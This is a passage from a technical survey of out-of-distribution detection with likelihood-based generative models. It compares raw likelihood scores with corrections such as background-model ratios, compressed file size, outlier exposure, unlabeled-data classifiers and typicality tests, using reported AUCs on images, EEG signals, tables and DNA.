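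Kim and Yoon then built a detector on this effect. It adds noise to every test image, with more noise for images that are less similar to the training images, as measured by a network pretrained on ImageNet. The score is the likelihood of the noisy image. With CIFAR-10 as the inliers and house numbers as the outliers, the AUC rose from 0.026 to 0.992.

The similarity measure alone, however, scored 0.995 and did at least as well as the full method on nine of ten pairs of datasets. When Kim and Yoon discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise, the AUC was 0.994. The likelihood mostly reflected how much noise the method had added, and the information about which images were out-of-distribution came from the other network.

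Corrupting the inliers gives a cleaner test, because the original and corrupted images show the same thing. *The Signal in the Noise* tests 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10 photographs. The likelihood score separated images with added Gaussian noise from the originals almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. The AUC was 0.20 for Gaussian blur and 0.19 for altered contrast, which means that these corrupted photographs usually received higher likelihoods than the originals. The average AUC over all 19 corruptions was 0.59.

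The same pattern appears in medical signals. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) tested detectors on EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They trained a continuous flow directly on two-second, 19-channel segments from a hospital dataset of more than 2,300 people, then altered test segments to mimic recording or processing errors.

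| Change to the EEG signal | AUC of the likelihood score |
|---|---|
| Remove frequencies above 45 Hz | 0.461 |
| Remove frequencies above 30 Hz | 0.246 |
| Remove frequencies above 15 Hz | 0.016 |
| Sample at 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 0.143 |
| Swap two channels | 0.607 |
| Shuffle all channels | 0.823 |
| Measure voltages relative to one electrode at the top of the head | 0.950 |

Removing high frequencies smooths the signal, and the more Bomatter and Gouk removed, the more normal the result was according to its likelihood score. Sampling at twice the expected rate also makes the model's input smoother.

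The training data gave each voltage relative to the average of all 19 channels, so the channels always added up to zero. Unlike shuffling the channels, changing the reference electrode generally makes that sum nonzero, which places the altered signals where inliers never occur and probably explains the high AUC.

The errors matter for diagnosis. A classifier correctly labeled 80.5% of unaltered EEG segments as normal or abnormal. Its accuracy dropped to 67.5% on an equal mixture of those segments and copies sampled at 200 Hz, which implies about 54.5% on the copies. A likelihood score would have flagged the unaltered segments before most of the copies.

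*The Signal in the Noise* proposes a goodness-of-fit test that uses the same flow without computing a likelihood. A well-trained flow turns an inlier image into thousands of values that should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The test checks whether the values follow that distribution and whether they form regular patterns, which their normal density can't detect because it depends only on the sum of their squares. It compares both results with those for held-out inliers and uses the more extreme one as the score.

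This test had an AUC of 0.946 with CIFAR-10 as the inliers and house numbers as the outliers, compared with 0.105 for the likelihood. It averaged 0.85 on the 19 corruptions and scored 0.990 on EEG signals without frequencies above 15 Hz. It scored only 0.671 at telling celebrity faces from CIFAR-10 images. It also flagged some ordinary CIFAR-10 images with large plain backgrounds, because the flow had not learned to turn them into proper noise.

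### Tables

Likelihood scores have done better on tables, where each input is a row of measurements, such as the properties of a particle collision. Kirichenko and colleagues tested RealNVP on two tables from particle physics, with 15 and 50 features. They trained it on one class of events and used the other as outliers, and the AUCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.88. Without results for other detectors, we can't tell whether the likelihood score did badly or the classes were hard to separate.

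*Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) compares 14 methods on all 47 tables in ADBench, a standard benchmark for anomaly detectors. The likelihood score from NICE, an early and simple flow, had the highest mean AUC, 0.8575. DRL, a neural network method from 2025, came second with 0.8363. Isolation forest, a popular older method that looks for inputs that are easy to separate from the rest, reached 0.8014. The likelihood score ranked in the top two on 40% of the tables and ninth or lower on 6%.

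The conditions were favorable in two ways. Kim and colleagues trained on half of the normal rows in each table and tested on the other half together with all the anomalies, so the training data contained no anomalies. They also used one group of settings per method for all the tables, and chose the group with the highest mean AUC on those same tables. That choice requires labeled anomalies, which users usually lack. Every method had this advantage, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but the AUCs are probably higher than a user would get. A lead of 0.02 could also depend on which settings Kim and colleagues tried for each method.

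More flexible flows didn't do better than NICE, which beat RealNVP on every overall measure and MAF on five of the seven tables where MAF trained stably.

Kim and colleagues also asked how often the likelihood fails in the way it does on house numbers. They argue that a low AUC isn't enough to show this, because some outliers are hard for every method. By their definition, a counterintuitive failure occurs when

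- the share of other methods that have a higher AUC than the likelihood score is above a threshold β, and
- the smallest lead among those methods is above a threshold γ.

They tried values of β from 8/13 to 12/13 and values of γ from 0.3 to 0.6, and found no failures on any table.

The second condition makes failures hard to find. If twelve methods beat the likelihood by 0.4 and a thirteenth beats it by 0.001, the smallest lead is 0.001 and the case doesn't count. The largest lead any method had over the likelihood on any table is more informative. It was 0.166, on a table about yeast where the likelihood's AUC was 0.465 and eight of the other 13 methods were also below 0.5. The likelihood's AUC was below 0.5 only on that table, but it was between 0.5 and 0.6 on four others, so likelihood can be a weak detector on tables without being much worse than the alternatives.

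Part of Kim and colleagues' explanation is that tables have fewer dimensions. Most ADBench tables have under 100 features, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Kim and colleagues use the entropy formula to study inliers with independent features and outliers whose lower entropy outweighs their divergence from the inliers. They prove that a lower bound on the average log-likelihood gap then falls in proportion to the number of features. This allows a larger reversal but doesn't guarantee one, and they need a stronger condition on each feature to guarantee that the gap is negative.

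Converting images into nearly independent components and keeping only some of them tests the effect of dimension. With CIFAR-100 images as the inliers and house numbers as the outliers, the AUC rose from 0.08 with 1,024 components to 0.35 with 30. With the roles exchanged, the same reduction lowered the AUC from 0.99 to 0.86. Extra dimensions therefore strengthen the likelihood score's existing tendency to rank one distribution above the other, and hurt the score only when the outliers have the lower entropy.

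The other part concerns correlation. Neighboring pixels are usually similar, while the columns of a table, such as age, income and blood pressure, can be less closely related. To measure correlation across a whole dataset, Kim and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the data really vary in and divided this by the number of features, so a lower ratio means stronger correlation. The ratio was at most 2% for four image datasets and between 39% and 81% for the four tables they list as examples.

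They also point out that the ratio tended to be low where the likelihood score did less well, falling below 0.4 on 75% of the 28 tables where the score ranked third or worse. To show that correlation made the difference, we would also need to know how often the ratio was low on the other 19 tables.

The variety of the anomalies may matter as much as the number of features or their correlations. If faulty measurements and fraudulent payments vary more than ordinary ones, they have higher entropy, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's formula favors the likelihood score in any number of dimensions.

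### Features from trained networks

A density model can also be fitted to the internal features that a trained network computes from each image, rather than to the pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted RealNVP to features from EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet. With CIFAR-10 as the inliers and house numbers as the outliers, the AUC rose from 0.06 on pixels to 0.73 on features. For the other five pairings of CIFAR-10, celebrity faces and house numbers, the AUC on features was at least 0.9998. The features still had 1,792 dimensions, so the reduction in dimensions is unlikely to explain an improvement this large.

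Järve and colleagues tested features more thoroughly, using ResNet-18 classifiers that were each trained on the dataset that supplied the inliers. They estimated the density of the features with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise gradually added to the data. The learned denoising steps define a differential equation that carries each input to noise. As with a continuous flow, solving this equation while tracking the change in volume gives the likelihood, up to numerical error.

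The test sets come from the OpenOOD benchmark, which divides outliers into near and far. For CIFAR-10, the near outliers are everyday photographs from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far ones are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet-200 consists of 200 ImageNet classes. Each cell below gives the AUC for near outliers, then for far ones.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
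|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood from the diffusion model | 0.873, 0.917 | 0.762, 0.794 | 0.522, 0.638 |
| Density of the resulting noise only | 0.894, 0.925 | 0.759, 0.781 | 0.591, 0.711 |
| Likelihood from a single normal distribution | 0.692, 0.754 | 0.705, 0.672 | 0.709, 0.772 |
| Best of six other detectors | 0.906, 0.935 | 0.811, 0.829 | 0.837, 0.939 |

On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model's likelihood came close to the best of the other detectors, even though the last row picks the best one separately for each test. With house numbers as the outliers, its AUC was 0.933, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for the flows on pixels. It also scored well above a plain normal distribution that treats the features as independent.

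On ImageNet-200, however, the plain normal distribution beat the diffusion model's likelihood by 0.19 AUC on near outliers, where the diffusion model was barely better than guessing, and by 0.13 on far outliers. Järve and colleagues suspect that their network was too small for 200 classes or needed more training. Either problem would mean that the network estimated the density poorly, but the AUCs alone can't confirm this, because a cruder density sometimes detects outliers better, as in the experiment with two Glow models.

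The diffusion model had still learned something useful about ImageNet-200. Järve and colleagues also measured how well it predicted the added noise when conditioned on each of the classifier's five most likely classes. A score based on these errors reached 0.809 on near outliers and 0.857 on far ones, though the classifier's predictions contributed to these results.

The second row of the table shows again how the result depends on the reference measure. The score in this row omits the volume factor and uses only the normal density of the noise that an input maps to. If the diffusion model were exact, this would be the density of the inliers in noise coordinates instead of feature coordinates, and the best score for outliers that are uniform in noise coordinates. Omitting the volume factor changes the AUC by up to 0.07 with the same model and test images.

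Järve and colleagues conclude that features are a suitable space for density-based detection. Their CIFAR-10 results support this, but their ImageNet-200 results leave it unclear how far the conclusion extends. A density model can also outperform other methods on features and still detect outliers poorly. Kim and colleagues applied NICE to ten sets of image and text features from ADBench, and its likelihood beat all six neural network methods on nine of them. Its AUC was 0.95 on features of CIFAR-10 images, but only 0.58 on features of house-number images and 0.50 on features of movie reviews.

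## Replacing the uniform distribution with another model of outliers

The likelihood score is the ratio q(x)/p(x) with a constant in place of the unknown q. Many proposed corrections replace that constant with a background model b(x), and the score becomes

log b(x) − log p(x).

Zhang and Wischik call b a proxy for the outlier distribution. They show that several methods with different motivations have this form, and argue that the ratio is the principled score, with plain likelihood as a special case.

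If the outliers follow b, this score is the best possible by the Neyman-Pearson lemma. More generally, it is the best possible exactly when q/p never falls as b/p rises. This condition also holds when q is a mixture of b and the inlier distribution. Multiplying b by a constant or changing coordinates doesn't affect the ranking. But no choice of b works against every kind of outlier.

### General images and altered inliers

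An obvious background model is a density fitted to a large, varied collection of images. The score is then best against outliers from that collection. It tends to miss outliers that resemble the inliers more than they resemble the collection. For images unlike either, such as medical scans, it compares two tiny densities from models that were trained on no similar images. Zhang and Wischik suspect that real images work well as background data because they overlap with the images researchers later use as outliers. They leave open which background model works best across many kinds of outlier.

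Some researchers instead use the collection to retrain the density model so that inliers get a higher log-likelihood than the example outliers by a set margin, and still use the likelihood as the score. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) lists an AUC of 0.758 for this method with CIFAR-10 as the inliers and house numbers as the outliers, compared with 0.984 for a classifier trained with example outliers.

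In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) made their background data from the inliers. The inliers were 250-letter DNA fragments from ten classes of bacteria known before 2011, and the outliers were fragments of the same length from 60 classes discovered after 2016. A fragment's likelihood depended heavily on its GC content, the share of its letters that are G or C, which unrelated bacteria can have in common. To correct for this, the team changed each letter of the inlier fragments with probability μ to one of the other three, and trained a second model of the same design on the altered fragments.

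Their argument assumes that an input has a background part x_B and a characteristic part x_S, which are independent. If both models describe the background equally well, the background cancels:

log b(x) − log p(x) ≈ log b(x_S) − log p(x_S).

Under these assumptions, the score can't detect outliers that differ from inliers only in their background. The cancellation is also only approximate. With μ = 0.2, for example, the alterations lower a GC content of 70% to about 65%.

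The ratio raised the AUC on DNA from 0.626 to 0.755. With clothing as the inliers and handwritten digits as the outliers, the AUC rose from 0.089 to 0.994, and with CIFAR-10 and house numbers it rose from 0.095 to 0.930. Optimality doesn't explain these gains, because the score is optimal against altered inliers and handwritten digits are not altered pictures of clothing. A likelier explanation is that both models give high densities to plain black areas, so dividing one by the other removes most of that effect. An image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels.

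Ren and colleagues chose μ, and the strength of a penalty on large network weights, by testing on other outliers. For the digits, they used a set of printed letters. The method therefore used some information about outliers, although they also found that simulated outliers can be used to choose μ.

### Compressed file size

Serrà and colleagues noticed that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave their highest likelihoods to images of a single color and their lowest to random noise. When they simplified the noise by averaging increasingly large blocks of pixels, the likelihood rose steadily. The size of an image's compressed file, a rough measure of its complexity, correlated with its log-likelihood at between −0.90 and −0.96. File size alone, used as a score, gave an AUC of 0.077 on images of house numbers, almost the same as the likelihood's 0.083.

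Let L(x) be the length of the compressed file in bits. A lossless format gives every image its own string of bits, and if a decoder can always tell where each string ends, the values 2^(−L(x)) add up to at most 1. They can therefore serve as a background model:

b(x) = 2^(−L(x)), which gives the score −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

The score is the number of bits the density model would need to encode the image, minus the number the general-purpose format needs. The following example uses made-up but plausible numbers for two small color images.

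| | Photograph (inlier) | House number (outlier) |
|---|---|---|
| −log₂ p(x), in bits | 9,600 | 6,500 |
| File size L(x), in bits | 12,900 | 8,000 |
| Corrected score | −3,300 | −1,500 |

The likelihood score flags the photograph first, because 9,600 is more than 6,500. The corrected score flags the house number first, because the file sizes differ by 4,900 bits and the log-likelihoods by only 3,100. If a less efficient format needed 10,000 bits for the house number, its corrected score would be −3,500 and the photograph would come first again.

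Serrà and colleagues suggest zero as a possible threshold, because a positive score means that the format describes the image better than the model does. In this example it would flag neither image, so a good ranking doesn't guarantee that zero is a good cutoff.

The choice of format also affected their results. For a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUC on house numbers was 0.787 with PNG files, 0.950 with FLIF and 0.974 with JPEG2000. For one trained on clothing, the AUC on digits was 0.841 with PNG, 0.997 with FLIF and only 0.493 with JPEG2000.

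This score is optimal against outliers whose probability halves with each extra bit of file size, so that any particular plain image is far more common than any particular detailed one. It misses outliers for which the density model saves as many bits over the format as it does for inliers, such as other everyday photographs. With CIFAR-100 as the outliers and FLIF as the format, the AUC was 0.736 for Glow and 0.535 for PixelCNN++.

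*The Signal in the Noise* tested the correction in 2026 with PNG files and continuous flows, including some flows trained on datasets that Serrà and colleagues had not trained on.

| Inliers | Outliers | Likelihood | Corrected by file size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.782 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.496 | 0.615 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 |
| House numbers | Celebrity faces | 0.999 | 0.884 |
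| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 |
| Celebrity faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.077 |

The correction helped when the inliers were CIFAR-10 images and hurt in the other four cases. An AUC of 0.077 means that the flow trained on faces usually saved more bits relative to PNG on house numbers than on faces. A better format might have changed this, but a user with only inliers could not tell which format to choose.

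### Local features and uncertain labels

A background model can also be a deliberately limited model of the inliers. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, trained one PixelCNN to predict each pixel from all earlier pixels and another to predict it only from earlier pixels at most three rows or columns away. They assume that the full density is proportional to the local density times a factor for larger structure, so dividing by the local density leaves that factor. The table shows each model's bits per dimension after training on CIFAR-10.

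| Test images | Full model | Local model | Average score (full − local) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 | −0.13 |
| Celebrity faces | 3.33 | 3.35 | −0.02 |
| House numbers | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0.00 |

Modelling larger structure saved about 400 bits on an average CIFAR-10 image, 60 on a face and none on a house number. On average, the score therefore ranks both kinds of outlier above the inliers, whereas the likelihood alone ranks house numbers far below them.

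Samples from the local model have the local texture of the inliers but no larger structure, so the score is optimal against outliers of that kind. If the assumed factorization holds, the score misses outliers that differ only in fine texture, such as a slightly grainy copy of an inlier. For models trained on clothing, enlarging the neighborhood from one pixel to five reduced the average gap in score between digits and clothing from 0.35 to 0.09 bits per dimension. With a large enough neighborhood, the two models would be identical and the score would be constant.

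Zhang and Wischik extend the idea to classifiers. A common score is the entropy H(x) of the predicted class probabilities, which is high when the classifier is unsure. They write it as a ratio by taking

b(x) ∝ e^(H(x)) · p(x),

and remark that they know of no work on what such outliers would look like. The formula gives a partial answer. With K classes, e^H ranges from 1, when the classifier is certain, to K, when it considers all classes equally likely. The implied outliers are therefore ordinary inliers with the ambiguous ones over-represented by a factor of up to K. With ten classes, no score could detect them with an AUC above 0.76. The entropy score misses unfamiliar inputs that the classifier labels confidently, as happened with the tumor samples.

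The exponential is only one option, because the entropy score is just as optimal against a density proportional to g(H)·p for any increasing g, including ones that concentrate the outliers much more. One can write any score as a likelihood ratio in this way, but doing so is useful only if there is an independent reason to expect outliers of the implied kind.

Some corrections don't use a background model. Choi and Jang, who had also found that Glow assigns too high a likelihood to house numbers, trained several density models and subtracted the variance of their log-likelihoods from the mean. Higher variance therefore counts as evidence that an input is an outlier. Serrà and colleagues list a reported AUC of 1.000 for this score with CIFAR-10 and house numbers. *The Signal in the Noise* obtained 0.332 with five continuous flows, because the variance was about as high on inliers as on outliers.

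### Training a classifier on example outliers

A developer who has samples of inliers and outliers can train a classifier to separate them instead of fitting two densities, because both methods give the same ranking in the ideal case. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses this approach to score each pixel of an image separately, with a stand-in set of outliers.

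Many detectors train on both example outliers and class labels for the inliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what several of them would compute with unlimited data and perfect training. Let w(x) be the probability that x is an inlier rather than one of the example outliers. Let c(x) be the probability of the most likely of the K known classes, given that x is an inlier. In the table, low values indicate outliers.

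| Method | Ideal output | Same ranking as the likelihood ratio? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier separating inliers from example outliers | w | Yes |
| Ratio of two density models | p/q | Yes |
| Energy score | Increases linearly with w | Yes |
| Extra class for outliers, scored by its probability | w | Yes |
| Extra class for outliers, scored by the likeliest known class | w·c | No |
| Outlier Exposure | w·(c − 1/K) + 1/K | No |

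The energy score combines a classifier's raw outputs into one number. Training pushes this number in opposite directions for inliers and example outliers. Outlier Exposure trains a classifier to give all known classes equal probability on the example outliers, then uses the classifier's highest class probability as the score.

The last two methods also depend on c, the classifier's confidence about which known class an inlier belongs to. Suppose there are ten classes. Input A is an inlier with probability 0.98, but its most likely class has a probability of only 0.30. Input B is an inlier with probability 0.30, and its most likely class has a probability of 0.95. The likelihood ratio flags B first. So does w·c, but narrowly, with 0.285 for B and 0.294 for A. Outlier Exposure flags A first, with outputs of 0.296 for A and 0.355 for B.

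Adding c can only make the ranking worse if the real outliers have the same distribution as the examples, but it may help if they don't. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10 as the inliers and OpenImages, a large set of photographs, as the example outliers. The table shows the percentage of outliers each detector missed when it flagged 5% of the inliers. The mean covers seven outlier sets and excludes OpenImages.

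| Score | OpenImages | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of an ordinary classifier | 63.7 | 47.9 | 60.4 | 53.0 |
| Energy score | 1.4 | 10.4 | 65.6 | 18.6 |
| Extra class, scored by its probability | 0.05 | 2.4 | 72.0 | 18.8 |
| Extra class, scored by the likeliest known class | 1.7 | 7.5 | 55.2 | 16.5 |
| Outlier Exposure | 3.5 | 9.6 | 54.1 | 15.2 |

The two scores from the network with an extra class give the cleanest comparison because only the formula differs. On new images from OpenImages, the source of its training outliers, the pure likelihood ratio missed far fewer outliers, as the theory predicts. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the inliers, including c reduced the misses from 72% to 55%. Neither formula was better overall. Across five combinations of inliers and example outliers, the main methods had average miss rates of 18.4% to 19.6%,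 against 60.8% for an ordinary classifier, so the example outliers mattered much more than the formula.

Two methods with the same ideal ranking can also perform very differently after training. Ren and colleagues trained a classifier to separate images of clothing from altered versions of those images, and its AUC was 0.455 when the outliers were digits. The ratio of two density models, which estimates the same quantity, had an AUC of 0.994. Bitterwolf and colleagues found the two approaches about equally good in their comparison, so the size of the gap probably depends on the data and the training.

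### Learning from unlabeled inputs

Example outliers are a guess about what a detector will meet. Scott and Blanchard replace the guess with unlabeled inputs from the setting where the detector will work. Suppose a share π of these inputs are outliers, where π is unknown but above zero. The unlabeled inputs then have the density

h(x) = (1 − π)·p(x) + π·q(x),

and dividing by p(x) gives

h(x)/p(x) = (1 − π) + π · q(x)/p(x).

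The right-hand side increases with q/p, so both ratios rank inputs in the same order. A classifier that learns to separate known inliers from unlabeled inputs therefore learns the optimal ranking for the real outliers without any labeled outliers.

In the four-cell example with concentrated outliers, the likelihood ratios in cells 1 to 4 are 1.40, 0.33, 0.67 and 2.00. If a fifth of the unlabeled inputs are outliers, the values of h/p are 1.08, 0.87, 0.93 and 1.20. The order is still 4, 1, 3, 2, but the values are much closer together, so getting the order right takes more data.

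To see how much more, let α be the intended false-positive rate and suppose the detector exceeds it by at most ε. Let E be the extra share of unlabeled inputs that the detector accepts compared with the best rule at α. The share of unlabeled inputs that any detector accepts is

π · (share of outliers missed) + (1 − π) · (1 − false-positive rate).

Subtracting the same expression for the best rule and solving for the missed outliers gives

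extra outliers missed ≤ [E + (1 − π)·ε] / π.

Suppose ε is zero and E is 0.01. If half of the unlabeled inputs are outliers, the detector misses at most 2 percentage points more outliers than the best rule. If a tenth are outliers, the limit is 10 points, and if one in a hundred is, the limit is 100 points, which is no guarantee at all. When the detector comes from a class with finite VC dimension, E and ε shrink roughly as one over the square root of the sample sizes. If outliers are ten times rarer, the same guarantee therefore takes about 100 times as much data.

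Scott and Blanchard compared this method, which uses unlabeled data, with a plain density estimate on standard classification datasets, using one class as the inliers and the other as the outliers. On the "banana" data, where the classes hardly overlap, the AUC was 0.933 for their method and 0.917 for the density estimate. On the "splice" data, where many outliers lie among the inliers, it was 0.946 for their method and 0.425 for the density estimate. On the "waveform" data, with outliers making up only a tenth of the unlabeled sample, it was 0.893 for their method and 0.824 for the density estimate.

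The unlabeled sample also gives a lower limit on π. Even a detector that caught every outlier would flag only a share π + (1 − π)·FPR of the unlabeled inputs, where FPR is its false-positive rate. Hence

π ≥ (share of unlabeled inputs flagged − FPR) / (1 − FPR).

If a detector flags 5% of known inliers and 12% of unlabeled inputs, at least 7.4% of the unlabeled inputs are outliers, apart from sampling error.

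Scott and Blanchard's fallback, for samples that may contain no outliers, is to add a small share ρ of uniform points. With no real outliers and ε at zero, the detector's excess misses against uniform outliers are at most E/ρ. With real outliers, the bound becomes

extra outliers missed ≤ (E + ρ) / [π(1 − ρ)].

For π = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the added points alone contribute up to 10 percentage points. Reducing ρ to 0.001 cuts this to 1 percentage point, but if there are no outliers, E must then be well below 0.001 for the guarantee to be informative. Scott and Blanchard note that points from any other background distribution could replace the uniform ones.

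The method assumes that the inliers in both samples have the same distribution. If a hospital replaced its scanner between collecting the two samples, the classifier could learn to recognize the new scanner. The detector is also optimal only for the kinds of outlier in the unlabeled sample, so the guarantee doesn't cover new kinds that appear later. *Medix* (2025) continues work on the approach, using unlabeled data and statistics of a network's gradients to detect outliers.

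### Flagging densities that are too high

A typicality test keeps the density model but flags unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, use the score

|−log p(x) − H|,

where H is the average of −log p over the training data. To judge a batch of inputs, they average −log p over the batch before subtracting H. They set the threshold by drawing many batches of the same size from held-out inliers and seeing how large the score gets by chance.

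For a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, the score is half the difference between d and the squared distance from the center. With 3,072 dimensions, the center scores 1,536 while most inliers score below about 40, so the test flags the center as an outlier.

The typicality test also implies a model of outliers. It is optimal when q/p rises with the distance between log p(x) and its average. This requires outliers to gather where the density is unusually high, unusually low or both, and otherwise to vary as inliers do. Plain images are outliers with unusually high density. With CIFAR-10 as the inliers, *The Signal in the Noise* reports that typicality had an AUC of 0.790 on house numbers, compared with 0.105 for the likelihood. On photographs with reduced contrast, the AUCs were 0.69 for typicality and 0.19 for the likelihood.

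The test misses outliers whose likelihoods are close to the inliers' average. If log-likelihoods are normally distributed with the same mean in both groups but vary only 80% as much among the outliers, the AUC is 0.43, because outliers are then more typical than inliers. Something similar happened with celebrity faces, where the AUC was 0.421. Typicality also ranked some CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds among the most suspicious inputs.

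Testing larger batches makes a small difference in average likelihood easier to detect, but it doesn't help when the averages are equal. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that their test can fail at any batch size if the outliers' typical set lies inside the model's. This is more likely when the model has high entropy, because its typical set is then larger.

In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) propose another test based on the difference between the typical set and the region of highest density. They conclude that when likelihood fails to detect outliers, the density model isn't necessarily at fault.

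Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath object that the typical set is an arbitrary boundary, which their coin-flip example illustrates. The typical set differs from other small sets with high probability in that its members are all about equally probable, and Zhang et al. see no reason why a detector should use that property.

Minimum-volume sets support their objection, because the smallest set that holds 95% of the inliers includes the peak of the density. Flagging points at the peak as outliers makes sense only if one expects outliers to be concentrated there. An engineer whose camera sometimes records blank frames has good reason to expect this if the density model assigns those frames as high a density as the image models in these experiments assigned to plain images.
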